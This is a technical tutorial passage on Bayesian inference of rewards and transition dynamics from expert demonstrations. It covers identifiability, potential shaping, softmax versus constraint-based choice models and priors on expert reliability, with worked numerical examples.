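# Bayesian Posteriors over Models Learned from Expert Demonstrations

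## What an expert's actions reveal and what they leave open

Learning a model from expert demonstrations means inferring from recorded behaviour what the expert wanted, how the world responds to the expert's actions, or both. A demonstration is a record of the situations an expert faced, the actions the expert took and the situations that followed. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives physicians' treatment decisions, workers' choices between job offers and expert pilots' helicopter flights as examples. These records don't include the expert's aims or the outcomes of actions the expert never took. Many different models therefore fit the same record, and Bayesian methods return a probability distribution over those models instead of a single best one.

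A simpler approach is to copy the expert by fitting a rule that maps situations to actions. This works while circumstances stay the same, but a model is useful when they change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and has varied so little that economists cannot predict the effect of a lower tax from past behaviour alone. Instead, they estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the market would settle under other rates. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps. Its engineers used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function for routes, which assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is for the traveller. The function had 360 million parameters, and the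 recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Work on that scale generally yields a point estimate, meaning a single model. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this can be a problem. Several reward functions may explain the same behaviour equally well however many demonstrations there are, and in practice demonstrations are limited. More data would fix only the second problem, and a point estimate alone indicates neither.

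The question has been studied under several names. Kalman studied it in 1964 as inverse optimal control, economists developed it from the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice, and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) then put a probability distribution over reward functions. Kang proves that the economists' model and a widely used machine-learning model give identical choice probabilities when their scales match, so results from either field carry over to the other.

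### States, actions and Q-values

Both fields describe sequences of choices as a Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* introduces at length. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, and it has to include everything about the past that matters for what happens next. An action, a, is one of the options open to the expert in that state. The transition dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities of each next state s′, given the present state and the action taken. The reward, R(s), is a number that says how good a state is for the expert; some versions attach it to the action as well. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so that the total an expert pursues is

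R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A policy, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted total reward of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and V(s′) is the largest Q-value available in s′.

An expert's actions are evidence about the model only because a competent expert tends to take actions with high Q-values. Inferring the model from those actions is hard because the Q-value formula multiplies rewards by transition probabilities, so a single choice is evidence about both at once. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) starts from this problem and presents an early method that estimates the two together.

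### A choice between a known action and an unseen one

Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, open with a diagram of one state, one goal and two actions, only one of which the expert ever takes. It needs only a few numbers to become a working example. From the starting state, action a1 reaches a goal worth 10 with known probability 0.8; otherwise the episode ends with nothing. The discount factor is 0.95. The expert always takes a1. Nobody has seen a2, and its probability of reaching the goal, p2, is unknown. The two Q-values are

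Q(a1) = 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6

Q(a2) = 0.95 × p2 × 10 = 9.5 × p2

The single factor of 0.95 appears because the reward belongs to the goal state, which is one step ahead. Ramachandran and Amir use this convention. Sutton and Barto assign the reward to the transition and don't discount it, which would give 8 and 10 × p2. Either way, a2 becomes the better action when p2 passes 0.8. The gap between the two Q-values does change with the convention, so anyone who borrows a numerical tolerance from another text should check which convention that text uses.

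The ordinary way to estimate transition dynamics is to count. Let N(s, a, s′) be the number of times action a in state s led to s′. To avoid dividing zero by zero, the analyst adds a small constant δ to every count:

T(s′ | s, a) = (N(s, a, s′) + δ) / Σ (N(s, a, s′) + δ)

For a2 all the counts are zero, so with two possible outcomes the estimate is δ/(2δ), or 0.5, for any δ. This estimate contains no information about a2. If the analyst had listed three possible outcomes, the same formula would have given 1/3.

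Planning with the counted model happens to do no harm here, since 9.5 × 0.5 is 4.75 and a1 still comes out ahead. But if a1 reached the goal only 40 per cent of the time, its Q-value would be 3.8, and the counted model would recommend a2, the action the expert has consistently passed over. This can happen because counting uses only the transitions in the demonstrations and ignores the expert's choice of actions.

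The expert's steady preference for a1 suggests that p2 is below 0.8, since an expert who knew that a2 reached the goal nine times in ten would take a2. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably the expert picks the better action, and on whether the expert knows something about a2 from training or from experience outside the log. If the expert has never had any reason to compare the two actions, the preference may be habit, and p2 is as uncertain as before.

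### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule is the device for combining such evidence with what one believed beforehand. Write M for a model and D for the demonstrations. The prior, p(M), is the probability of each model before anyone looks at the demonstrations. The likelihood, p(D | M), is the probability that the demonstrations would have come out as they did if M were true. The posterior, p(M | D), is the probability of each model once the demonstrations are taken into account:

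p(M | D) = p(D | M) × p(M) / p(D)

The denominator is the same for every model and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

For example, suppose p2 could only be 0.3 or 0.9, each with prior probability one half, and somebody tried a2 once and reached the goal. The likelihoods are 0.3 and 0.9. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.15 and 0.45, and dividing by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75.

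Different point estimates of this posterior can favour different actions. The most probable value of p2 is 0.9, which puts Q(a2) at 8.55 and favours a2. The posterior mean is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.75, which puts Q(a2) at about 7.1 and favours a1. The mean is the right summary for maximising expected reward from this one decision, because Q(a2) is linear in p2. For rewards, Ramachandran and Amir note that the mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error, while the most probable reward function is often a poor representative because the posterior tends to have several peaks. The maximum-likelihood model, another common choice, leaves out the prior.

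In the running example nobody tries a2, so the recorded transitions are equally probable under every value of p2 and cannot move the prior. Whatever the demonstrations teach about p2 has to come through the expert's choices. Written out in full, the likelihood has a place for both kinds of evidence:

p(D | M) = p(s₀) × ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ, M) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, and the product runs over the recorded steps. The formula assumes that the expert's policy stays fixed over time, as Ramachandran and Amir do. The factor π is the probability of the expert's action under the model, and it requires a choice model, which is an assumed link between Q-values and behaviour. The factor T is the probability of the outcome.

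### Inferring rewards and inferring dynamics

Two problems share this formula. In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst knows the dynamics and infers the reward. Benac and colleagues call their approach inverse transition learning, in which the analyst knows the reward and infers the dynamics.

When only the reward is unknown, the starting probability and the transition factors are the same for every candidate reward. As Bajgar and colleagues note, they cancel out of the posterior, so all the information comes from the expert's actions. When the dynamics are unknown, the observed transitions are direct evidence about the effects of the actions the expert took, and the expert's choices are indirect evidence about the effects of the other actions. The standard posterior over transition probabilities uses only the transition factors. Benac and colleagues add the evidence from the choices,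 and they know of no earlier method that infers a distribution over dynamics from expert demonstrations.

Whether the goal or the system's dynamics is harder to specify depends on the field. Benac and colleagues argue that, when treating low blood pressure in intensive care, clinicians can say fairly well what a good outcome is, but even specialists find it hard to write down how the body responds to a drug. Robotics often has the opposite problem. Rawat and Rust observe that chess has an obvious reward but cleaning a table does not.

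Many different reward functions can explain an expert's actions, even when the dynamics are fully known. Ramachandran and Amir give an example of a decision process with four states, in which the expert's preferred action in state s1 leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at s1 explains the policy, since the expert keeps returning there, but so does a high reward at s2 or at s3.

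The running example behaves the same way if p2 is known and the value of the goal, w, is unknown. If p2 is 0.5, Q(a1) is 0.76w and Q(a2) is 0.475w, so an expert who always picks the better action will pick a1 for every positive w. From that choice we can infer that the expert wants to reach the goal, but not whether the goal is worth 1 or 1,000. If p2 is also unknown, even that inference fails, because an expert trying to avoid the goal would also choose a1 if a2 led there more often.

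An expert's actions also depend on beliefs about the environment's dynamics, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) tries to infer these beliefs by giving people tasks with known rewards and fitting the transition model that best explains their actions. In a study with 12 players of the game Lunar Lander, the fitted model explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. With only one task, however, the transition model remains ambiguous, because a model in which every action leads to the best possible next state can account for anything the player does.

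Strictly, then, the choice of a1 is evidence that the expert believes p2 is below 0.8. Benac and colleagues infer that p2 actually is below 0.8 by assuming that the expert is close to optimal under the true dynamics. That assumption seems fair for experienced clinicians and common treatments, but it is weaker for a treatment the whole profession has avoided for reasons nobody has checked.

### The order of work

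It is best to build such a posterior in a fixed order, because early mistakes are hard to see later. The first step is to find out what the data leave undetermined. The expert's choices may bound p2, for example, but further choices of a1 will never determine its exact value. The second step is to decide whether to treat the choices as strict limits on the Q-values or to model the probability of each action. Only then is it clear how much the prior will have to settle, so choosing the prior comes third and computing the posterior fourth. The next step is to compare the posterior with a good point estimate, which takes far less computation and is sometimes all the task needs. If the posterior is still worth using, it can guide the choice of actions or of which demonstration to collect next. The last step is to test, on problems where the true model is known, whether the posterior's intervals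 contain the truth as often as they should.

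## Finding out which features of the model the data cannot determine

More demonstrations can reduce only some of the uncertainty about a model. In the running example, if the analyst had to estimate a1's success rate of 0.8 from the log, the standard error would be 0.04 after 100 attempts and 0.004 after 10,000. But for a2, an expert who always picks the better action reveals only that p2 is at most 0.8, however long the log is. A quantity like p2 is partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind would narrow it only to a set. The feasible set contains all models compatible with the observed behaviour under a stated assumption about the expert. Here it contains every p2 from 0 to 0.8.

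Theorems about sample size usually address only the error that comes from having too little data. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their measure of error leaves out differences along flat directions, which are changes to the model that leave the probability of the data unchanged, so an estimate can have a low error and still be far from the expert's reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise bounds the error in recovering one chosen member of the feasible set, which may not be the expert's reward.

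### Ng and Russell's conditions for an optimal policy

The feasible set has a simple form when the expert is optimal, the analyst knows the dynamics, and the reward depends only on the state. Ng and Russell derived linear conditions for this case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write them as

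(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, P_π is the same table for the actions the expert takes, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition is therefore that, from every state, the expert's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

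Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, which always work. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert switches from A to B and then stays there. If A has reward x and B has reward y, then under this policy B is worth 10y and A is worth x + 9y. Both of the expert's choices are optimal exactly when y ≥ x, so the expert's behaviour shows only that B's reward is at least as high as A's.

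Equal rewards also pass this test, whatever the policy. When every state has the same reward c, every state has the same value, c/(1 − γ), so all actions lead to equally valuable states and the left-hand side of the condition is zero. Amin and Singh point out that watching an optimal expert in more environments does not rule out equal rewards, because any behavior is optimal under them.

### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged

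More flat directions appear once the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. Give each state any number Φ(s), called a potential, and add to the reward R(s, a) the amount

γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where the average runs over the next states s′. This change is called potential shaping. It works like a loan: the expert receives γΦ(s′) on the way into s′ and repays Φ(s′) one step later, which after discounting comes to the same amount.

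To check this, suppose that the new Q-values are the old ones minus Φ(s). The value of each next state is then V(s′) − Φ(s′), and the Q-value formula gives

R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The two averages of Φ(s′) cancel, so every Q-value in a state shifts by the same amount and the differences between actions don't change.

In the two-state example, let the original reward be 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. Set Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

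| State and action | Original reward | Original Q-value | Shaped reward | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| A, switch | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, switch | 0 | 8.1 | −10 | −1.9 |

Under both rewards, switching beats staying by 0.9 in A, and staying beats switching by 1.9 in B. Yet the two rewards imply different motives. Under the original, the expert enjoys being in B. Under the shaped version, the expert gets nothing for being in B, but gets 9 for pressing the switch in A and loses 10 for pressing it in B.

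Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state. This is harmless in a task that never ends. If the expert can end the task early, a bonus for every step before the end gives the expert a reason to delay, so the analyst has to set Φ to zero in states where the task is over.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves an optimal expert's behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh treat rescaling rewards, or adding a constant to all of them, as a change of units. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states lead to the same optimal policies in every environment. They call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability, and they call the remaining ambiguity, which evidence from another environment might remove, experimental unidentifiability. With a softmax expert, who takes each action with probability proportional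 to exp(βQ), rescaling does change behaviour unless β changes to compensate. The next section covers this problem.

The data also leave rewards undetermined in states the expert never visits. If every episode began in B, an optimal expert would never visit A, and the rewards in A could take any values too low to make going there worthwhile. A softmax expert eventually tries every action, so with unlimited data from one, the only unvisited states would be those that cannot be reached from the starting point.

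### Optimal and softmax experts leave different sets

Suppose the analyst knows nothing about the four rewards in the two-state example except that switching is better in A and staying is better in B. The advantages of the better actions are

in A: 0.1R(A, switch) + 0.9R(B, stay) − R(A, stay)

in B: 1.9R(B, stay) − 0.9R(A, switch) − R(B, switch)

An optimal expert's behaviour shows only that neither quantity is negative. A softmax expert with β = 1 would switch in A 71 per cent of the time and stay in B 87 per cent of the time. The log-odds of those frequencies are 0.9 and 1.9, so the analyst learns both quantities exactly. These two equations reduce the four-dimensional space of rewards to a two-dimensional surface, whereas the optimal expert's two inequalities leave a region that is still four-dimensional. The softmax expert's mistakes are informative because their frequency depends on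 how much worse they are than the best action.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the general result for a softmax expert. They assume that the analyst knows the dynamics, γ, β and the exact policy, and that the reward depends on the state and action. For any choice of a value v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function produces both the observed policy and those values:

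R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γΣT(s′ | s, a)v(s′)

With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so n dimensions of the reward remain undetermined. Some widely used maximum-entropy methods in effect set v to a constant, as if the expert were myopic, so anyone who uses them picks one member of the feasible set, perhaps without noticing. In Kang's form of the result, two rewards lead to the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. The econometricians Magnac and Thesmar had established this equivalence in 2002.

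In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) let the reward also depend on the next state. A softmax policy then determines the reward only up to potential shaping and shifts of reward among an action's possible next states that leave the action's average reward unchanged. They prove this both for experts who use ordinary Q-values and for those in Cao and colleagues' model, whose Q-values account for the randomness of their own later choices.

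For an optimal expert, Skalse and colleagues assume that the expert takes every optimal action with some probability. A new reward R₂ is then compatible with the policy if and only if one can find a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions the expert takes. Under this assumption a constant reward no longer fits every policy, since an indifferent expert would use every action. It is a strong assumption for real experts, who often settle on one of several equally good options out of habit.

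### When the dynamics are unknown

Counting transitions recovers the dynamics if the expert keeps taking every action in every state. A softmax expert does this, as Cao and colleagues note, provided every state can be reached from every other. An optimal expert does not, so the data cannot determine the effects of actions it never tries.

When an action has more than two possible outcomes, the data leave more undetermined than the single interval for p2 suggests. Suppose a2 reaches the goal, worth 10, with probability p, reaches a halfway point, worth 5, with probability q, and otherwise earns 0. The expert's preference for a1 then implies that 10p + 5q is at most 8. Lowering p by 0.1 and raising q by 0.2 leaves this sum unchanged. The expert's preference in that state limits only one weighted sum of the outcome probabilities, however many outcomes the untried action has.

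If the goal's value w is also unknown, choosing a1 implies only that w(0.8 − p2) is not negative. The expert may be seeking the goal or avoiding it, so the choice alone rules out no value of p2. Knowing that w is positive restores the upper limit of 0.8 on p2, even if its size is unknown.

The same is true in general, because Cao and colleagues' formula works for any transition probabilities. Whatever the dynamics, some rewards reproduce the expert's policy exactly, so if the reward is unrestricted, the expert's choices cannot rule out any dynamics. Information about the dynamics must then come from recorded transitions or from restrictions on the reward.

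In the running example, even exact choice frequencies would not determine the goal's value and p2 separately. An advantage of 2.85 for a1 is consistent with a goal worth 10 and p2 at 0.5, a goal worth 5 and p2 at 0.2, or a goal worth 30 and p2 at 0.7. Trying a2 and recording the outcomes would determine the true p2, but not what the expert believes p2 to be.

### Evidence and assumptions that shrink the set

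Watching experts with the same reward in two different environments can remove the ambiguity due to shaping. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that an analyst can check by computer. For each action a, place the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where the numbers 1 and 2 mark the two environments. Stack the resulting rows for all actions. Two softmax experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank

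2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The unknowns are the values of every state for each expert, 2|S| numbers in all, and the only freedom left is the harmless constant. If the rank is lower, some potential in one environment and another potential in the other produce the same change in the reward, which is how *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the failure.

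Observing experts with two different discount factors can be enough to tell rewards apart. When both experts face the same dynamics, Rolland and colleagues' condition simplifies to a rank check. Every other action's transition matrix is subtracted from that of one reference action, and the stacked differences must have rank |S| − 1. In the two-state example, the difference between stay and switch has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the rank is 1, as required. A second softmax expert with a discount factor of 0.5 would switch in A 62 per cent of the time under the original reward and 99 per cent under the shaped reward. An optimal expert with that discount factor would switch every time under both, so observing it would not distinguish the two rewards.

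Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, however many experts are observed, when part of the state, such as the weather or customer demand, evolves independently of everything else, including the expert's actions. Their model of a firm's investment decisions has 400 states and includes random productivity shocks of this kind. Identifying the reward required a matrix of rank 799, but the matrix from two experts had rank 552. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (output, capital and investment), the same two experts determined it exactly, though this relies on having chosen the right features.

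An analyst who can design the environments can do much better. In Amin and Singh's method, the optimal expert first chooses between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once, until the analyst has identified the best and worst states. For each remaining state, the expert then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the expert is nearly indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. For d states and an accuracy of ε, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε). This method requires complete control over the dynamics, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. They also studied mazes in which the experimenter can only place walls. The best result from any single maze still had a maximum error above 5, with a top reward of 10.

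Changing an expert's companions can help in the same way as changing the environment. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) considers agents who care about their own rewards and, to an unknown degree, about others'. If each agent appears in two groups that behave differently enough, a similar rank condition guarantees that the degree of altruism is identifiable exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant. In simulated three-player games, the paper's main method had an altruism error of 0.352 with one group and 0.024 with four, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Both runs used 200 demonstrations in total, so the improvement came from the variety of groups. Another of the paper's methods improved only from 0.059 to 0.040, which suggests that the main method itself also contributed substantially to the single-group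 error.

Assumptions can also shrink the set without new evidence. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study rewards that may change over time and select the explanation with the fewest changes or the fewest underlying features. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state at zero, and Kang shows that this determines all the other rewards. Kang describes it as a normalisation that does not restrict the preferences the model can represent. In the two-state example, fixing the reward of switching at zero yields the original reward, while fixing the reward of staying at zero yields the shaped one. The choice does not affect behaviour in the demonstrated environment, but it can greatly affect behaviour in other environments.

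### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues propose treating ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every model in the feasible set leads to the same answer. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that recovering the expert's true preferences is necessary for understanding them but not for imitating the expert.

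Shaped rewards share their optimal policies while the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed. Suppose someone swaps the two controls in A, so that "stay" leads to B and "switch" does nothing. Under the original reward, the best plan is to move to B and remain there. Under the shaped reward, pressing "switch" in A still earns 9 each time, so pressing it forever is worth 90, while going to B is worth only 63.9. A planner using the shaped reward would therefore never reach B, and would earn nothing under the original reward.

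The problem arises because the analyst attached the 9 to the action. If the analyst had attached it to the move from A to B, the shaped reward would have kept the same optimal policies after the swap, since potential shaping defined on actual transitions preserves optimal policies under any dynamics. But the demonstrations do not show which version is right, because "switch" never left the expert in A in the original environment, so they contain no evidence about the reward for that outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general when rewards may depend on the next state. For every state and action whose dynamics have changed, the feasible set then contains reward functions that give every possible average reward in the new environment.

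A learned reward can transfer to a new environment even if the data do not fully identify it. Rolland and colleagues show that the rewards compatible with two experts are safe to use in a third environment exactly when observing an expert there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards further, and they give a rank test for this. In one of their experiments, a random wind pushed the agent around a grid. No number of experts could identify the reward, but the reward recovered from four experts with different winds gave the optimal policy under a new wind.

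### A procedure to follow before fitting

The following steps need only the structure of the model and a table of counts from the log.

1. Write down the unknown quantities, the assumed choice model and the decision the model has to support. List every state the expert never visited and every action the expert never took.

2. For a softmax expert, write the log-odds of the actions in each state, and the probabilities of the recorded transitions, as functions of the unknowns. Differentiate them with respect to each unknown and collect the derivatives in a matrix. The number of flat directions is normally the number of unknowns minus the rank of this matrix. The two-state example has four unknown rewards and a rank of 2, which leaves two. The test is local, so look separately for distant alternatives, such as a bad goal combined with a high p2.

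3. For an optimal expert, work with the inequalities. When they are linear, a linear program can find the smallest and largest feasible value of any quantity that is linear in the unknowns. For p2 in the running example, these are 0 and 0.8.

4. Look for directions that are nearly flat, in which the data would be informative only in enormous quantities. Very small singular values of the matrix reveal them. When the analyst has estimated the transition matrices for two experts with an error of at most ε, Rolland and colleagues' rank condition is certain to hold if the second-smallest singular value exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, an error of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 0.09.

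5. Move the model along each flat direction, confirm that the likelihood stays the same, and recompute the decision. If the decision changes, look for demonstrations from another environment, or record that the prior will have to settle the matter.

In the running example, a1 remains the better choice for any value of p2 between 0 and 0.8. But if a1 becomes unavailable and the alternative to a2 is a third action that reaches the goal half the time, the right choice depends on whether p2 is above or below 0.5, which the demonstrations do not determine.

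## Turning the expert's choices into constraints or probabilities

The third action reaches the goal half the time, so knowing the probability that p2 exceeds 0.5 helps in choosing between that action and a2. If the expert chose a1 on 20 occasions, for example, this probability can range from 2 to 34 per cent, depending on which choice model the analyst assumes.

### Deleting models or reweighting them

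A hard constraint deletes every model that fails to explain the expert's choices. Benac and colleagues assume an epsilon-optimal expert, who only takes actions whose Q-value is within ε of the best. They also assume that any action the expert avoids is worse, by at least ε, than every action the expert takes. With ε = 1, the running example then requires

7.6 − 9.5 × p2 = 9.5(0.8 − p2) ≥ 1

so p2 is at most about 0.69. All values below this limit keep their relative probabilities, and all values above it drop to zero.

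The softmax choice model deletes nothing. It makes better actions more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. When β is 0 the expert picks at random, and as β grows the expert comes closer to always picking the best action. With two actions, only the gap between their Q-values matters:

π(a1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−9.5β(0.8 − p2)))

The likelihood of 20 choices of a1 is this probability to the 20th power. With β = 1, that likelihood is 0.99 at p2 = 0, 0.32 at p2 = 0.5 and 0.002 at p2 = 0.69. The softmax model therefore nearly rules out p2 = 0.69, which satisfies the constraint.

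The table gives the likelihood of each p2 relative to p2 = 0. The last row assumes that all values from 0 to 1 were equally probable beforehand.

| | Constraint, ε = 1 | Softmax, β = 10 | Softmax, β = 1 | Softmax, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p2 = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| p2 = 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| p2 = 0.9 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.0008 |
| Probability that p2 exceeds 0.5 | 28% | 34% | 5% | 2% |

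A less reliable expert, with β = 0.1, provides stronger evidence against p2 = 0.5 because an erratic expert would hardly ever choose a1 20 times running unless a2 were far worse. Even at p2 = 0, such a run would have a probability of only 0.0005. Averaged over all values of p2, the run is about 6,000 times as probable with β = 1 as with β = 0.1, so the log is good evidence against a β that low. But the run is less than twice as probable with β = 10 as with β = 1, so the log is little help in choosing between those two values, even though the probability that matters is 34 per cent with β = 10 and 5 per cent with β = 1.

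### Slips, habits and options the expert does not rank

A constraint depends only on which actions the expert took, so one choice of a1 sets the same limit as a thousand. Suppose the expert took a1 19 times and a2 once, and ignore the outcome of a2. Both actions now count as good, so the constraint requires their Q-values to be within 1 of each other, which puts p2 between 0.69 and 0.91. The softmax model with β = 1 treats a2 as an occasional mistake and fits best when p2 is about 0.49. If the single a2 was a slip or a recording error, the constraint has moved the estimate of p2 in the wrong direction.

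The softmax model gives wrong estimates when the frequency of a choice reflects something other than its quality. Benac and colleagues point out that clinicians often use several drugs with similar, reasonably good effects without ranking them, and avoid poor treatments without ranking those either. If a hospital uses one of two equally good drugs three times as often because it is easier to stock, the softmax model will rate that drug as more effective, while the constraint implies only that the two are close.

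The constraint fits such experts better, but it needs enough visits to each state. If an expert picks evenly between two equally good actions, there is a 50 per cent chance that two visits will show only one of them, and a 6 per cent chance that five visits will. When this happens, the constraint wrongly treats the missing action as at least ε worse.

Benac and colleagues used simulations to compare point estimates from the constraints and the softmax model. In a gridworld, a small maze of squares, both led to near-optimal actions in 65 per cent of states. In randomly generated environments, the constraints led to near-optimal actions in 76 per cent of states and the softmax model in 54 per cent. But the simulated experts were ε-optimal, which favours the constraints. For intensive-care data, where the true ε is unknown, they used held-out records to choose ε = 5 and found similar performance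 with 10 and 15. Their full system applies the constraints to all visited states at once.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions a compromise for modelling people's choices between pairs of options, which assumes a fixed probability of error however large the gap between the two. If the expert acts at random 10 per cent of the time, a1 has probability 0.95 whenever p2 is below 0.8 and 0.05 whenever it is above. Twenty choices of a1 then practically rule out values of p2 above 0.8 but don't favour any value below 0.8 over another, and one slip hardly changes this.

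### Only beta times the reward

When the dynamics are known and the reward is not, β and the reward appear in the softmax formula only as a product. If p2 is 0.5 and the goal is worth w, the log-odds of choosing a1 are 0.285βw, so a goal worth 10 with β = 1 leads to the same behaviour as a goal worth 100 with β = 0.1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats an expert with an unexpected β as one with a rescaled reward.

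A wrong β can badly distort the inference when there are few demonstrations and the size of the reward is roughly known. Suppose the goal is worth either 10 or −10, and an expert with β = 0.1 takes the worse action 43 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 1 will treat one such action as favouring the wrong value by 17 to 1, when the correct ratio is 1.3 to 1. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong β doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies if the analyst knows the expert's exact policy and the reward can have any scale. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that inferring it from data helps even when people's errors are systematic. The assumed β still matters with more demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues tried every pairing of four true and four assumed values of β, and β explained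 more of the variation in their results as the number of demonstrations grew.

When the reward is known and the dynamics are not, assuming the wrong β gives a wrong estimate of the dynamics. If p2 is 0.5 and β is 1, the expert picks a1 94.5 per cent of the time. From that frequency, an analyst who assumes β = 2 will infer that p2 is 0.65, and one who assumes β = 0.5 will infer that it is 0.2. The analyst can instead estimate β from another choice in the log, between two actions whose effects are well known, by dividing the log-odds of that choice by the known gap in Q-values. This works as long as the expert is equally reliable in both situations.

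### Priors over how good the expert is

Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge in a footnote that the probabilities should also depend on their version of β, but they fix it for simplicity. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, instead give β its own prior and sample it together with the reward, so the posterior over rewards includes the uncertainty about the expert's reliability.

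The same two researchers soon came to find the softmax form "rather awkward and hard to justify". Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, put the prior on ε, the amount by which the expert's policy may fall short of the best one. Their method has four steps:

1. Infer a distribution over the expert's policies from the recorded actions, without referring to any reward.
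2. For each sampled policy and each candidate reward, compute how much the policy loses compared with the optimal one.
3. For a given ε, keep only the rewards under which the loss is at most ε, and divide the probability among them.
4. Average the results over the prior on ε.

The same steps work for p2. A policy of always taking a1 loses nothing if p2 is at most 0.8, and loses 0.95 if p2 is 0.9. With a uniform prior on p2 and an exponential prior on ε with mean 1, the posterior density at p2 = 0.9 is about 36 per cent of the density at any value below 0.8. The density therefore falls gradually above 0.8 instead of dropping to zero at a fixed limit. A clinical team may find it easier to say how much benefit patients lose through a typical colleague's decisions than to suggest a value for β.

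### The missing normaliser in the 2007 likelihood

Anyone who implements the original Bayesian method from the paper should check one formula. Ramachandran and Amir give the probability of a recorded state and action as exp(αQ(s, a))/Z, where α plays the role of β and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Since Z is a sum of terms that contain Q-values, it changes with the reward function. But their formula for the posterior absorbs it into a single constant,

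p(R | D) = exp(α Σ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) × p(R) / Z′

and their proof that the sampler converges quickly also leaves it out.

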